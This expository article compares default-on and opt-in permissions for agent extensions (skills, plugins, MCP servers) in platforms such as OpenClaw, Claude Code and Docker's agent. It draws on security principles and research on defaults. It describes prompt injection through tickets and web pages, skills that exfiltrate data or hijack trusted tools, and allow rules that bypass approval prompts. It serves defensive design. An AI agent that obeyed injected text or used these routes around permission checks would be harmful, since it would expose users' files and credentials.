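# Default permissions and opt-in consent for third-party extensions in AI agent platforms

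## Extensions, permissions and shared deployments

An AI agent platform is software that runs a language model in a loop with tools and lets outside developers add more tools or instructions. Examples include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. An extension is any third-party addition to such a platform, whether its author calls it a skill, a plugin or an MCP server.

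Some extensions only give the model text to read, while others can run commands on the machine that hosts the agent and access its files and passwords. Every platform therefore has some rule, written or not, about what an extension may do before a person has agreed to it. Under default permission, an extension has access unless someone takes it away. Under opt-in consent, it gets access only after a user or administrator approves that extension. Many platforms mix the two. The mixture matters more when several people share one agent, because whoever approves an extension may be deciding for the others.

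### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the agent loop with a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The platform first assembles a prompt from the message, the chat history, its stored memory and short descriptions of the available tools and skills. The model then produces text. If the text contains a tool call (a tool's name with arguments, such as a request to a weather service), ordinary program code in the platform parses the call, runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt. The model runs again on the longer prompt and may produce another call that writes the spreadsheet. This repeats until the model signals completion or the platform reaches its step limit, and the user then gets a reply.

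In this arrangement, the model emits text and the platform acts on it, for example by opening a file, so the platform's code is the natural place for a permission check. The prompt is the weak point. Pirch and colleagues studied four OpenClaw-type agents, and all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. A sentence on a web page can then influence the next tool call, much as a sentence from the user would. Deliberately planting such a sentence is called prompt injection.

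### Where an extension runs

| Extension | What runs | Where | With whose rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions that the model reads, and often scripts | Scripts run as commands on the agent's machine | Those of the account the agent runs under |
| Plugin (OpenClaw's native kind) | Program code | Inside the platform's own process | The platform's |
| Local MCP server | A separate program | On the same machine as the platform | The same as the platform's |
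| Remote MCP server | A separate program | On its operator's machine | The operator's, plus any account access the user gives it |

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task. Its one required file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a description and continues in ordinary prose. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill loads. At startup, only the name and description enter the prompt. When the model judges the description relevant to a request, it reads the full instructions, and if those point to a script, the agent runs it through the shell. The script's output enters the prompt, but its source code never does.

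According to Pirch and colleagues, the model picks a skill's tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions under a different model or in a different conversation. They call it a misconception that a skill is a fixed workflow. Claude Code has an exception. A skill's author can include a line containing a command, and Claude Code runs the command and replaces the line with its output before the model reads the skill, so the model doesn't judge whether the command should run.

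Of these terms, "plugin" varies the most in meaning, but broadly it is a package that adds code, tools, skills or event handlers to the platform. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins of 2023–2024 ran entirely on their providers' servers and put no code on the user's machine, as Li and colleagues note. By contrast, OpenClaw loads native plugins into its own process, according to its *Plugin internals*. They run with the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw itself, according to the advisory in Vulners' *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary*. In Claude Code, a plugin can be a skill folder with one extra file, which lets it bundle MCP servers and hooks (commands that the platform runs automatically when an event occurs).

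An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from November 2024. The platform keeps one connection per server, merges their tools into a single list for the model, and routes each call to the server that provides the tool. The protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the platform launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the protocol's documentation gives the example of Sentry, an error-monitoring service that runs its server on its own platform.

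The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and it makes the platform responsible for enforcing this. The restriction is effective for a remote server, which receives only what the platform sends. It limits little beyond the messages sent to a local server, because a program running with the user's rights can open the user's files directly, including any transcripts the platform has saved to disk.

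Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted interface but with full local rights under Claude Code, which has since added its own isolation modes. A sandbox is an environment, enforced outside the model, that limits which files, programs and network addresses code can reach. How safe a skill is therefore depends partly on where it is installed.

### Why shell access is different

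Shell access lets an agent run operating-system commands with the rights of the account it runs under. Unlike a calendar tool, which accepts a date and a title, a shell tool accepts any command the operating system can run, so a single permission gives the agent access to files, saved credentials, the network and the machine's other programs.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives an example of a malicious startup command for a local server. The one-line command fetches and runs a software package, then sends the user's private SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers, to an outside address. It works without exploiting a flaw in the operating system, because the user's account already has permission to do all of this.

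Shell access also bypasses narrower limits on other tools. A platform might keep its file-reading tool out of a certain folder, but standard commands such as *cat* and *grep* can still read the files there. Pirch and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which a skill changes the setting that determines where the system looks for programs. The skill can then substitute another program for a trusted tool, and the agent will keep calling it by the old name. They recommend narrow interfaces for file writes, network access and credentials instead of unrestricted commands. A sandbox also helps if it covers everything the command line can reach, but it protects very little if it covers only some tools and leaves the shell unrestricted.

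### Four decisions

"Installing" an extension can involve up to four decisions: whether to add it, whether to enable it, what access to give it, and whether to allow each action.

An extension is present once its files are on the machine or its address is in the configuration, and almost anyone can put them there. Vendors ship extensions with the platform. An administrator can install one for a whole organisation. In Claude Code, for example, a skill in the managed settings applies to all the organisation's users, while a skill in a personal folder applies to one. A developer can add a skill to a shared code project, and other developers on the project then get it with the code. Pirch and colleagues observe that OpenClaw-type agents can even install skills from a marketplace themselves.

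An extension can be present without being loaded. OpenClaw finds plugins by reading their descriptions, then marks each one enabled, disabled or blocked before loading any code. The user or an administrator usually decides whether to enable an extension, though a vendor can decide in advance by shipping it switched on. When an extension arrives with a project, the user can object before it is enabled. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, loads a project's skill folder as a plugin only after the user accepts a workspace trust dialog.

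Administrators, users and extension authors can all influence what an enabled extension can access. Administrators can restrict access with a sandbox or an allowlist, which names the only extensions, tools or commands that anyone may use. Users affect it by choosing which accounts to connect. Extension authors have some influence, but others can't rely on it much. The skill format has an optional field, allowed-tools, in which the author names the tools the skill may invoke. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies this field, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. The same skill can therefore run with the author's list in Claude Code and with the host application's list in an agent built with the SDK.

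Over-privilege is access beyond what an extension's task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition depend on the user's request. An action is over-privileged if the request did not authorise it, or if the task would succeed just as well without it. One of the paper's cases is a published skill for tracking "deep work" sessions. A user who asks for a graph of the last seven days needs the skill to read local records and draw a graph. The skill's instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram recipient, and to collect network settings and command history for transmission. Sending the report might be proper if the user had asked for it. This dependence on the request seems to me awkward for anyone designing permissions, because a fixed grant made at installation will be too wide for some requests or too narrow for others.

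Approval applies to a single action. The platform may show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action while the agent works. It may instead use automated review, in which a model decides, or apply rules that a vendor, an administrator or the user wrote beforehand. If the platform reads these rules from a project's settings file, the file's author may have decided for the user. Rules and automated review both reduce the number of prompts, which matters because people pay less attention as they answer more of them, a problem called approval fatigue.

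Approving an action is narrower than approving a goal. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a design in which an approval is tied to a digital fingerprint of the exact content and expires after fifteen minutes. If a teacher approves publishing 120 grades and one score then changes, the approval is no longer valid.

### Defaults and consent at each decision

A platform can require opt-in consent for one decision and grant permission by default for another, so "opt-in" is an incomplete description of a platform. Commonly, users must consent to enable an extension, which then has access by default. The Model Context Protocol's guidance tends toward this arrangement for local servers. It requires a platform that offers one-click setup to show the exact command and get the user's explicit approval before running it, but only recommends running the server in a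 sandbox with minimal rights.

Li and colleagues describe a consent gap in skills. They write 𝒜 for all the actions available to the agent and 𝒟 for the smaller set that a skill declares. The user agrees based on 𝒟 and any instructions they have read, but the grant covers all of 𝒜, including actions that nobody specifically considered. The grant also lasts into future sessions and survives changes to the skill, so the skill's author can later rewrite the instructions without needing new approval. These are properties of the skill format, and a platform can narrow the gap with approval prompts or a sandbox.

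The scope of a permission grant is what it covers, whom it applies to and how long it lasts. A grant might cover one action, one session, one user or everyone on the deployment, and a platform can set different rules for different scopes. clawpatrol, a gateway that runs plugins in a sandbox, accepts a plugin's declared network access on first use and blocks an upgrade that would broaden it. If a plugin needs full access to the host machine, clawpatrol requires the operator's explicit approval, and requires it again after an upgrade.

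The principles of the Model Context Protocol require platforms to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Whether a prompt appears therefore depends on whoever built or configured the platform.

### One user, a team, or separate tenants

When one person uses one agent, the person who consents to an extension is usually the person whose files are at risk. In a shared deployment, where several people use one running agent system, one person's consent can put another's files at risk. Colleagues who trust one another may accept that, but it is unacceptable for tenants, which are people, teams or organisations whose data must be kept from others on the same system.

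OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports a single operator or a mutually trusting team on each gateway, the process that receives messages and controls the agents. It does not support mutually untrusted users on one gateway, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. It recommends separate gateways for these users, ideally on separate machines or operating-system accounts. A session label directs a message to the right conversation but does not determine the sender's permissions.

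Approval prompts do not make a team's agent safe for multiple tenants. A prompt lets one person approve or reject one action, but it does not separate the files that the action can reach. OpenClaw describes its command approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent and relies on sandboxes and separate hosts for isolation.

An MCP server can also be multi-tenant, which is one of the deployment patterns in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). A remote server may serve many organisations that each run their own agent. The server itself must then keep those organisations separate, however their agents are deployed.

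### A running example

Suppose 20 teammates who trust one another share an assistant in their chat system. Any of them can message the assistant, which runs on a company server under a single operating-system account. A support engineer offers an extension that turns support tickets into shell commands. For example, when a customer reports that a disk is full, the assistant runs a command that deletes old log files.

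The engineer can install the extension by copying a folder onto the server. Whether she may also enable it for the other nineteen people depends on the platform and its administrator. If the extension is a skill, it uses the assistant's existing shell access, although deleting old logs needs only a small part of that access. Moving the ticket-reading logic to a remote MCP server would not change this much, since the server would still return a command for the assistant's shell to run.

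Customers outside the twenty-person team write the tickets, so trust among team members doesn't establish that the text reaching the shell is trustworthy. An approval prompt could let a person check commands before they run, but the team would have to decide who answers it: the colleague who asked for help, the engineer who wrote the extension, or anyone in the channel. The team would also have to decide whether an approval covers one command or every later ticket of the same kind, and what the assistant should do with a ticket that arrives at three in the morning.

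## Theoretical arguments for and against defaults that grant access

If the support engineer's extension were on by default, with access already granted, the twenty teammates would get its benefits immediately without having to decide anything, but they would also take on risks that none of them had considered. People debated this tradeoff long before AI agents existed, first for shared computers and later for phone and Facebook apps.

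### Refusing access unless someone has granted it

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for protecting data on shared machines. One of them, fail-safe defaults, requires a system to refuse access unless someone has specifically granted it.

Their main reason for denying access by default is that mistakes are easier to notice. If the administrator forgets to give the ticket assistant access to the log folder, the assistant fails to clear the disk, someone complains, and the administrator corrects the setting. If the assistant can instead reach everything except a list of forbidden folders, and the administrator forgets to list payroll, everything appears to work, so nobody looks for the error.

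The principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access is denied unless someone explicitly grants it, concerns access that nobody has considered. A vendor that reviews an extension and ships it enabled has made an explicit grant. The principle does not settle whether the vendor, an administrator or each user should make that grant, but it does count against a platform that enables any extension it finds in a folder.

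The principle of least privilege also applies to access that a vendor grants by default. It gives every program and user only the privileges needed for the job, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a suspected misuse. The principle is hard to apply to agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent typically has the same access to every tool whatever the task, and that a designer has no fixed program from which to work out what the agent needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for any increase. By that standard, a single approval at installation is also too broad, even if the user gave it willingly.

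Psychological acceptability, another of the eight principles, counts against denying access by default. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough for users to apply correctly as a matter of routine, and to match users' own idea of what they were protecting. Many consent screens do poorly on this. A user who wants old logs deleted may be asked about shell access and have to translate one into the other, a step where Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors. If people can't make sense of the refusals, they will approve everything, and a system that denies access by default will end up granting it.

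Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of what the stricter ones can achieve for skills. Its system denies any action that nobody has authorised and checks each sensitive action as it happens. In the paper's tests, the system reduced the success rate of malicious instructions that blended into a skill's ordinary text from 35.3% to 20.7%, which is useful but partial protection.

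### The confused deputy

Broad permissions are dangerous even when a program is not malicious. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives a "nearly true" account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

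Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first but became unsafe when the staff added the broad permission, so a review of the code alone would have found nothing wrong.

The ticket assistant could fail in the same way. A customer who has no account on the company's server writes a ticket naming a folder to clear. If the assistant passes that name to the shell, the customer is in effect using the assistant's permissions. A prompt injection in the ticket might also cause the assistant to do something other than clear a folder.

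Opt-in consent doesn't fix this, because all twenty teammates could agree to the extension and still have a confused deputy. Consent can only reduce the number of programs that hold broad rights. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would give the compiler a token for a file that the customer was allowed to write to, and the compiler could not use that token to reach the billing records. The nearest equivalent for the ticket assistant would be a tool that can delete files only in the log folder.

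### Why most people keep the default

Defaults matter even when anyone can change them, because people often leave them alone. The best-known evidence is about organ donation. In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported an online experiment with 161 people, who could change their answer with one mouse click. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default.

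The 79% suggests that low uptake of an extension under opt-in is weak evidence of how many people would want it if asked directly. By the same reasoning, a vendor can't assume that everyone who leaves an extension on chose it.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Compared with opt-in, an opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. Results varied widely, with 46 positive, ten showing no clear effect and two going the other way. Defaults had more effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Users could easily see a preinstalled extension as both, and switching it off also takes some effort.

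The 27 points are not a forecast for agent platforms, because the literature search ended in May 2017, years before such platforms existed. Researchers also disagree about the effects of nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) discusses reanalyses that put the average effect of nudges near zero after correcting for publication bias, but objects to treating that average as the main finding. The research blog Data Colada also argues against averaging very different interventions. Defaults are a narrower category, and Jachimowicz and colleagues found that their sample was, if anything, missing some large effects. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a default to shift choices toward the default option, though by an unknown amount.

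People can also agree to something without benefiting from it. According to *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), presumed consent is only one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate. A teammate benefits from an extension only when somebody uses it, but the extension's access can put her at risk even if nobody does.

### The case for granting access by default

One premise of this case is that people will add extensions anyway, so a small reviewed bundle is safer than whatever they find for themselves. Pan and colleagues lend this some support, counting more than 1.4 million available skills and suggesting that people may trust a marketplace enough to install skills without fully inspecting them. A bundle also limits the number of outside developers involved. Harkous and Aberer (2017), in *If You Can't Beat them, Join them*, simulated teams choosing apps that could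 read their shared cloud files. They measured privacy loss by adding up the share of a team's files that each app vendor could reach. Teams reduced this loss by up to 45% when they favoured vendors that a member had already authorised.

A review covers only the version reviewed, and a skill's author can change the skill later. Phones have a similar weakness. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (2020) describes how Android installs most updates without asking, and how an updated app with one permission in a group could then silently gain others in that group. A vendor that bundles reviewed extensions would therefore have to review every update to keep the bundle's advantage. The bundle must also replace extensions that people would have found themselves, or its risks will add to the risks of those extensions.

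The more basic problem is that a vendor can review an extension without turning it on by default. People who want it would still find a reviewed version first, and everyone else would avoid the exposure. This premise supports curation, but automatic access needs a further argument.

One argument for granting access by default is that a platform protects people better by asking for their approval less often. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) treats human attention as a finite resource that all warnings share. Approval fatigue from one kind of warning carries over to others that look similar, so unnecessary requests make necessary ones less effective. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) describes unnecessary requests as taking attention away from everything else that needs it.

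Experiments can measure how much attention falls, but even a steep fall would not justify granting every permission automatically. Felt and colleagues would do so only if the user could easily undo a permission's effects or if abuse would be no worse than an annoyance. They also wanted a record of which app had acted, so that users could remove an app that misused a permission. Of the 83 phone permissions they assessed, 55% could be granted automatically. Another 23% could be granted through something the user was already doing, such as picking a photo to share. Only 16% needed a prompt while the app was running, and 6% needed a warning at installation.

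Shell access fails both tests for an automatic grant because it can expose a private key, which is irreversible and much worse than an annoyance. A ticket that arrives at three in the morning is a harder case, because nobody is awake to answer a prompt. For actions that must run without immediate approval, Felt and colleagues fall back on a warning at installation, the mechanism they like least.

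Users' limited attention is also a weaker argument against requiring consent for extensions than against approval prompts. A team might enable a handful of extensions in a year, whereas an agent can prompt users for approval many times in an afternoon. A platform could drop most approval prompts and still require consent before enabling any extension.

Defenders of default grants can also argue that a vendor or administrator knows more than the average user, which is often true, at least about the code. But the right permission depends on the person and the situation, as Michael and Roesner point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). In their example, a vendor's rule lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This is too strict for someone who wants to use a specialist travel service and too permissive for someone who never wants to share a passport. An administrator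 knows the team better than the vendor does, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that administrators can also set policies too permissively. In a shared deployment, that mistake affects every user.

### When one person consents for others

A weakness of opt-in is that, in a shared deployment, one person may accept a risk for colleagues who were never asked. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision a negative externality.

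Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed the principle of least common mechanism, which holds that designers should minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because it has to satisfy every one of them. They preferred offering a function as a library to building it into the system's core, since a user who distrusted the library could choose not to use it. An extension enabled for the whole team resembles the function in the core, while one that each member enables separately is more like the library.

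Facebook apps showed how far one person's consent could reach. In 2013 the academic Aleksandr Kogan launched an app that collected data from its users' friends as well as from the users themselves. According to *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), it affected millions of people without their consent. Symeonidis, Shirazi and colleagues, in *Collateral Damage of Facebook Apps*, worked out how likely this sort of exposure was. If each friend *f* installs an app with probability Q_f, and the friends decide independently, the chance that at least one of them installs it is

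Ω = 1 − ∏(1 − Q_f).

They applied the formula to a travel app that fewer than one Facebook user in a hundred had installed. For a person with 200 friends, the chance that at least one friend had it was over 78%.

Harkous and Aberer found a similar effect among 183 Google Drive users. For people who shared at least 5% of their files, the median privacy loss from collaborators' apps was 39% higher than the loss from their own apps. For those who shared at least 60%, it was 523% higher. These figures are partly simulated, because the researchers didn't know which apps the collaborators had installed and assigned each collaborator the apps of a randomly chosen user. Still, one would expect collaborators' apps to cause more loss, since most people have several collaborators and each can let in a new vendor.

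### How many of the twenty are exposed

The Facebook formula also applies to the team of twenty. Suppose each member would enable the ticket extension with probability 0.05, independently of the others. A member counts as exposed if the extension can access that member's data, even if nothing goes wrong.

| Rule | Chance that anyone is exposed | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|
| On by default for everyone | 100% | 20 |
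| One member's opt-in enables it for all | About 64% | About 12.8 |
| Each opt-in covers only that member | About 64% | 1 |
| One administrator decides for all, approving with probability 0.05 | 5% | 1 |

If each member of a twenty-person team independently declines an extension with probability 0.95, all twenty decline with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one accepts. If one acceptance enables the extension for everybody, the expected number of people exposed is 0.64 × 20, or about 12.8. A platform with this rule could truthfully call itself opt-in, yet its expected exposure is nearly two-thirds of what it would be with the extension on by default. For a team of 100, the chance of at least one acceptance exceeds 99%.

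Individual opt-in and the administrator's decision both expose one person on average. With individual opt-in, somebody is probably exposed, but the chance that four or more people are exposed is below 2%. If the administrator decides, there is a 95% chance that nobody is exposed and a 5% chance that all twenty are. A team that mainly fears losing everyone's data at once should prefer individual opt-in. If a single leaked password would be about as bad as twenty, letting the administrator decide is better.

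These figures assume that members choose independently, which is doubtful for colleagues who talk to one another. If a shared recommendation led them all to accept or all to decline, the chance of at least one yes would fall from 64% to 5%. A recommendation might also make everyone more likely to accept. If each member had a 10% chance of accepting and choices were independent, the chance of at least one yes would rise to 88%. The expected exposure under individual opt-in is the number of members multiplied by their average probability of saying yes, whether or not their choices are independent.

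Individual opt-in depends on perfect isolation between members. If isolation fails completely, one member's opt-in exposes everyone, and the expected number of members exposed rises from 1 to 12.8. Even a 10% chance of complete failure raises it to about 2.2. Under the administrator rule, the number stays at 1 because that rule doesn't rely on isolation. Whether real platforms isolate their users is an empirical question, but the assistant in the running example uses a single operating-system account, so limiting who can call the extension would not limit whose files its commands can reach.

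The administrator's 0.05 probability of approval is also an assumption. An administrator who hears from every enthusiast on the team might approve much more often. Expected exposure would still be lower than when any member can enable the extension for everyone, as long as the administrator approves less than 64% of the time. The default-on figure assumes that nobody switches the extension off.

### The cost of never opting in

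A comparison of defaults has to count benefits as well as exposure. On exposure alone, the strictest rule looks best, since an extension that nobody enables exposes nobody. Suppose eight of the twenty people would benefit from the extension. Let v be the value to each of those eight, and h the average harm to each person exposed, including the small chance of something serious. Switching the extension on for everyone is worth 8v − 20h, which is positive only if v is more than 2.5 times h.

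If people opted in at random, individual opt-in would be worth 5% of that amount, and on average 7.6 of the eight would miss out. But people who expect to benefit are more likely to opt in. Suppose that only members of that group opt in, that one does so on average, and that isolation holds. Opt-in is then worth v − h, which is positive whenever the benefit exceeds the harm. If v is twice h, opt-in does some good while default-on does net harm. If v is more than about 2.7 times h, default-on is better, even though it exposes twelve people who don't benefit, because opt-in leaves seven others without something they would have valued.

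A platform could instead ask every member once, with no default. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention such active choice as an alternative to defaults. If all twenty answer accurately, the eight who benefit get the extension and the other twelve avoid it. If c is the burden of answering the question, the net benefit is 8v − 8h − 20c. This is better than default-on when c is less than 0.6h, which is likely for shell access but much less likely for an extension that changes the colour of a chart.

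Again, this works only with isolation. On the team's single-account server, eight acceptances would expose all twenty members, just as default-on would, and the members would also have had to consider the question. Asking everyone would then reduce exposure only if a refusal could keep the extension off for the whole team.

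## Platform documentation: what runs without being asked for

Current agent platforms usually apply their strictest defaults to extensions that arrive inside somebody else's project, and their loosest to those that the vendor ships or an administrator installs. A separate setting controls whether a person sees an approval prompt for each action, and Claude Code changed its default for that setting during 2026.

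The table compares four products by the decisions to add an extension, enable it, give it access and approve its actions. The OpenClaw row is based on OpenClaw's *Plugins* as of 30 May 2026. The row for Docker's agent, a program that runs agents from configuration files, is based on Docker's *Permissions* as of 26 November 2026. The Claude Code row is based on documentation Anthropic had online between 22 and 24 November 2026. The last product is an edition of Claude Desktop for organisations that reach Claude models through their own provider. Its row is based on Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* as of 23 November 2026.

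| Product | Adding | Enabling | Access | Each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The operator installs plugins, and many come bundled | Many bundled plugins start on; workspace plugins start off | Native plugins run inside the main process | Tool allowlists and command approvals, as the operator sets them |
| Claude Code | A user, a project or an administrator | The user approves a project's MCP servers and installs its plugins | That of the user's account, unless a sandbox or rule limits it | Automated review in most interactive sessions |
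| Claude Desktop, third-party edition | An administrator or, unless restricted, the user | The user chooses, unless an administrator makes a plugin compulsory | Plugins may run code on the user's device | An administrator can set allow, ask or blocked for each tool |
| Docker's agent | The user, sometimes from a web address or registry | The user starts the agent | The user's machine, unless sandbox mode is on | Read-only tools run; other actions prompt |

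### From installation to the first tool call in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's main switch for plugins is on by default, but the default for each plugin depends on where OpenClaw finds it. Many bundled plugins start enabled, including 25 model providers, two speech providers and a browser. The browser is probably the largest grant of these because it exposes the agent to prompt injection from web pages. A plugin in the workspace, the folder where the agent works, stays off until someone explicitly enables it, which fits the principle of fail-safe defaults.

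The allowlist has a less cautious default. If an operator lists any plugins in it, OpenClaw blocks all the others, even when a separate list of permitted tools contains a wildcard. But OpenClaw treats an empty list as unset, so an operator who deleted the last entry to permit nothing would remove the restriction. To permit nothing, the operator would have to turn off the main switch.

Two servers running the same version can apply the same restrictive allowlist differently, depending on the age of their installations. In new configurations, the allowlist also blocks any bundled model provider that it omits. Older configurations keep a looser rule after an upgrade until the operator opts into the stricter one.

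Some bundled plugins are nominally opt-in but switch on when the configuration names something that belongs to them, such as a model or a chat channel. This is usually what the operator wants, but an auditor who looks only for explicitly enabled plugins would miss them.

Suppose the support engineer packages her ticket extension as a native OpenClaw plugin. It would reach its first tool call like this:

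1. Someone with access to the server runs the install command and names a source: ClawHub (OpenClaw's marketplace), the npm package registry, a git repository or a local folder. For an npm package, OpenClaw works out the exact version, pins it, and cancels the installation if npm's record of what it installed doesn't match.
2. The gateway restarts, because it can't safely replace code that it has already loaded.
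3. OpenClaw searches its configured paths, the workspace, the global plugin folder and the bundle, then applies the enabling rules to each plugin it finds.
4. It loads the enabled plugins into its own process, where they register their tools.
5. When a teammate next sends a message, the model receives a tool list that includes the new tools, and it can call one.

The documented steps include no question about how much access the plugin should have. The decision to enable it can also be easy to miss, because OpenClaw's command-line instructions go straight from installing to restarting. Its instructions for managing plugins by chat do include an enable command, which only the owner can use. That command applies to the whole gateway, so the owner decides for all twenty teammates.

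OpenClaw does require a separate opt-in, through an explicit setting, before a plugin from outside the bundle can attach hooks to the conversation, for example to read the model's input or output. This helps against a plugin that collects more data than it needs, but it can't contain a malicious native plugin, because that plugin's code already runs in the same process as the conversation.

### Extensions that arrive with a project

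People often use Claude Code on repositories that strangers wrote. A repository can include MCP servers, plugins and skills, and Claude Code has different consent rules for each.

MCP servers have the strictest defaults. If a project's configuration file lists a server, Claude Code leaves it pending until the user approves it. A project can commit a settings file that approves all its own servers, but Claude Code ignores that approval in a folder the user has not trusted. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code still accepted approvals in untrusted folders if they came from a local settings file outside version control. A setting that rejects a server takes effect from any settings file, even in an untrusted folder.

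The user trusts a folder by accepting the workspace trust dialog. The rule implies that Claude Code will then honour the project's own approvals, so accepting the dialog may also allow the project's servers to run. Someone who accepts it to read a stranger's code could easily agree to run those servers without noticing.

Non-interactive runs of Claude Code, such as automated jobs with no user present, load a project's servers without asking, according to HostTracker, a monitoring company that publishes a guide to the configuration file. The guide is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own documentation. If it is right, the project's code runs before any tool call comes up for approval, because starting a local server means running a program. The default is stricter for the server's tool calls. Since version 2.1.302, non-interactive runs have started in Manual mode, in which Claude Code refuses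 any call that needs approval unless a rule or the surrounding program approves it.

A project can record that a plugin is enabled for every collaborator, but this doesn't download it. Each collaborator must run an install command once for each copy of the repository. Before installation in an interactive session, Claude Code shows a panel that can list the commands, hooks and servers the plugin would add. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the panel may instead show that Claude Code will discover the components during installation, so the user has to agree before seeing what the plugin contains. Installing a plugin also installs any others it depends on.

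A user who consents to one version of a plugin may end up running later versions without being asked again. By default, Anthropic automatically updates plugins from most of its official marketplaces, and the new versions load in the next session. Automatic updates are off for third-party marketplaces and for Anthropic's community marketplace, so those plugins usually stay the same until the user updates them. This protects against a hostile update from an unfamiliar author, but it also delays that author's security fixes.

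A plugin's author can be stricter than the platform and set the plugin to be off by default. The user then has to decide separately to install it and to enable it.

### What a skill's author can pre-approve

In Claude Code, a skill's allowed-tools field lets the model use the listed tools without an approval prompt during the turn that invokes the skill, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* as of 24 November 2026. Every other tool remains available under the user's usual rules, so the field does not limit the skill to the listed tools, although it looks as if it does. Li and colleagues were right that Claude Code applies the author's list, but it applies the list as advance approval.

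Anthropic's example is a skill for saving changes to a code repository. Its author lists three git commands, which stage files, commit them and show their status, and these run without permission prompts when the user invokes the skill. Claude Code handles any other command the skill leads the model to run as though the skill had no list. The permission ends when the user sends another message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. To remove tools, an author has to use a different field, disallowed-tools, whose effect also ends with the next message.

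Workspace trust doesn't control a skill's allowed-tools list, which Claude Code applies even during a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted. A repository can therefore include a skill that pre-approves its own shell commands, although it can't approve its own MCP server before the user trusts it. Anthropic acknowledges that a skill can grant itself broad access and advises people to review allowed-tools before running Claude Code in a repository. An organisation can block these grants by accepting permission rules only from its administrators.

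If the support engineer listed unrestricted shell access in her skill, a colleague who invoked it might see no permission prompts for the rest of that turn. Listing only a script that deletes old logs would be much safer. Anthropic documents this narrower pattern with a chart-drawing skill that pre-approves only one bundled script.

Claude Code restricts skills more tightly when it downloads them from a user's claude.ai account. A skill can include a command that Claude Code runs before the model reads the skill. When the skill is downloaded this way, Claude Code leaves the command as text and doesn't run it in an ordinary session on the user's machine. But since version 2.1.273, terminal sessions signed in to a claude.ai account have fetched that account's skills by default, including any that the organisation provides.

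### When the author and the user disagree

Docker's agent has unusually detailed rules for conflicts between an agent's user and its author. The author may be a stranger, because users can run configurations from a web address or a public registry.

The agent has four safety modes for actions that no specific rule covers. Strict mode asks before every action. Balanced mode runs actions labelled safe, such as listing files, and asks before running the rest. Restricted mode also runs actions labelled safe but refuses all others without asking. Autonomous mode runs everything. If nobody chooses a mode, the agent runs read-only tools and asks before using any others.

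An agent's author can set its default mode, including autonomous, but any mode the user sets takes precedence, so a user who wants prompts can set strict mode for all agents. If the user has set nothing, the author's choice applies, and a downloaded agent set to autonomous can run every tool without asking.

The author and the user can each list actions to deny, allow or ask about, and Docker's agent merges their lists. It checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, and uses the safety mode only if no rule matches. If a user chooses strict mode but downloads an agent whose author has allowed the shell, shell commands run without a prompt because the allow rule applies before strict mode does. An ask rule in the user's own configuration file would not help, because the agent checks it after the allow rule. A deny rule would block the commands, including any the user would want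 to approve.

Docker warns users to review third-party configurations and states that author defaults never outrank the user. That is true of safety modes, but it doesn't protect users from an author's allow rules. These seem to me at least as important, because one broad rule can remove most of the prompts that strict mode is supposed to produce. According to Docker, ask rules that the user sets during a session are an exception and always prompt.

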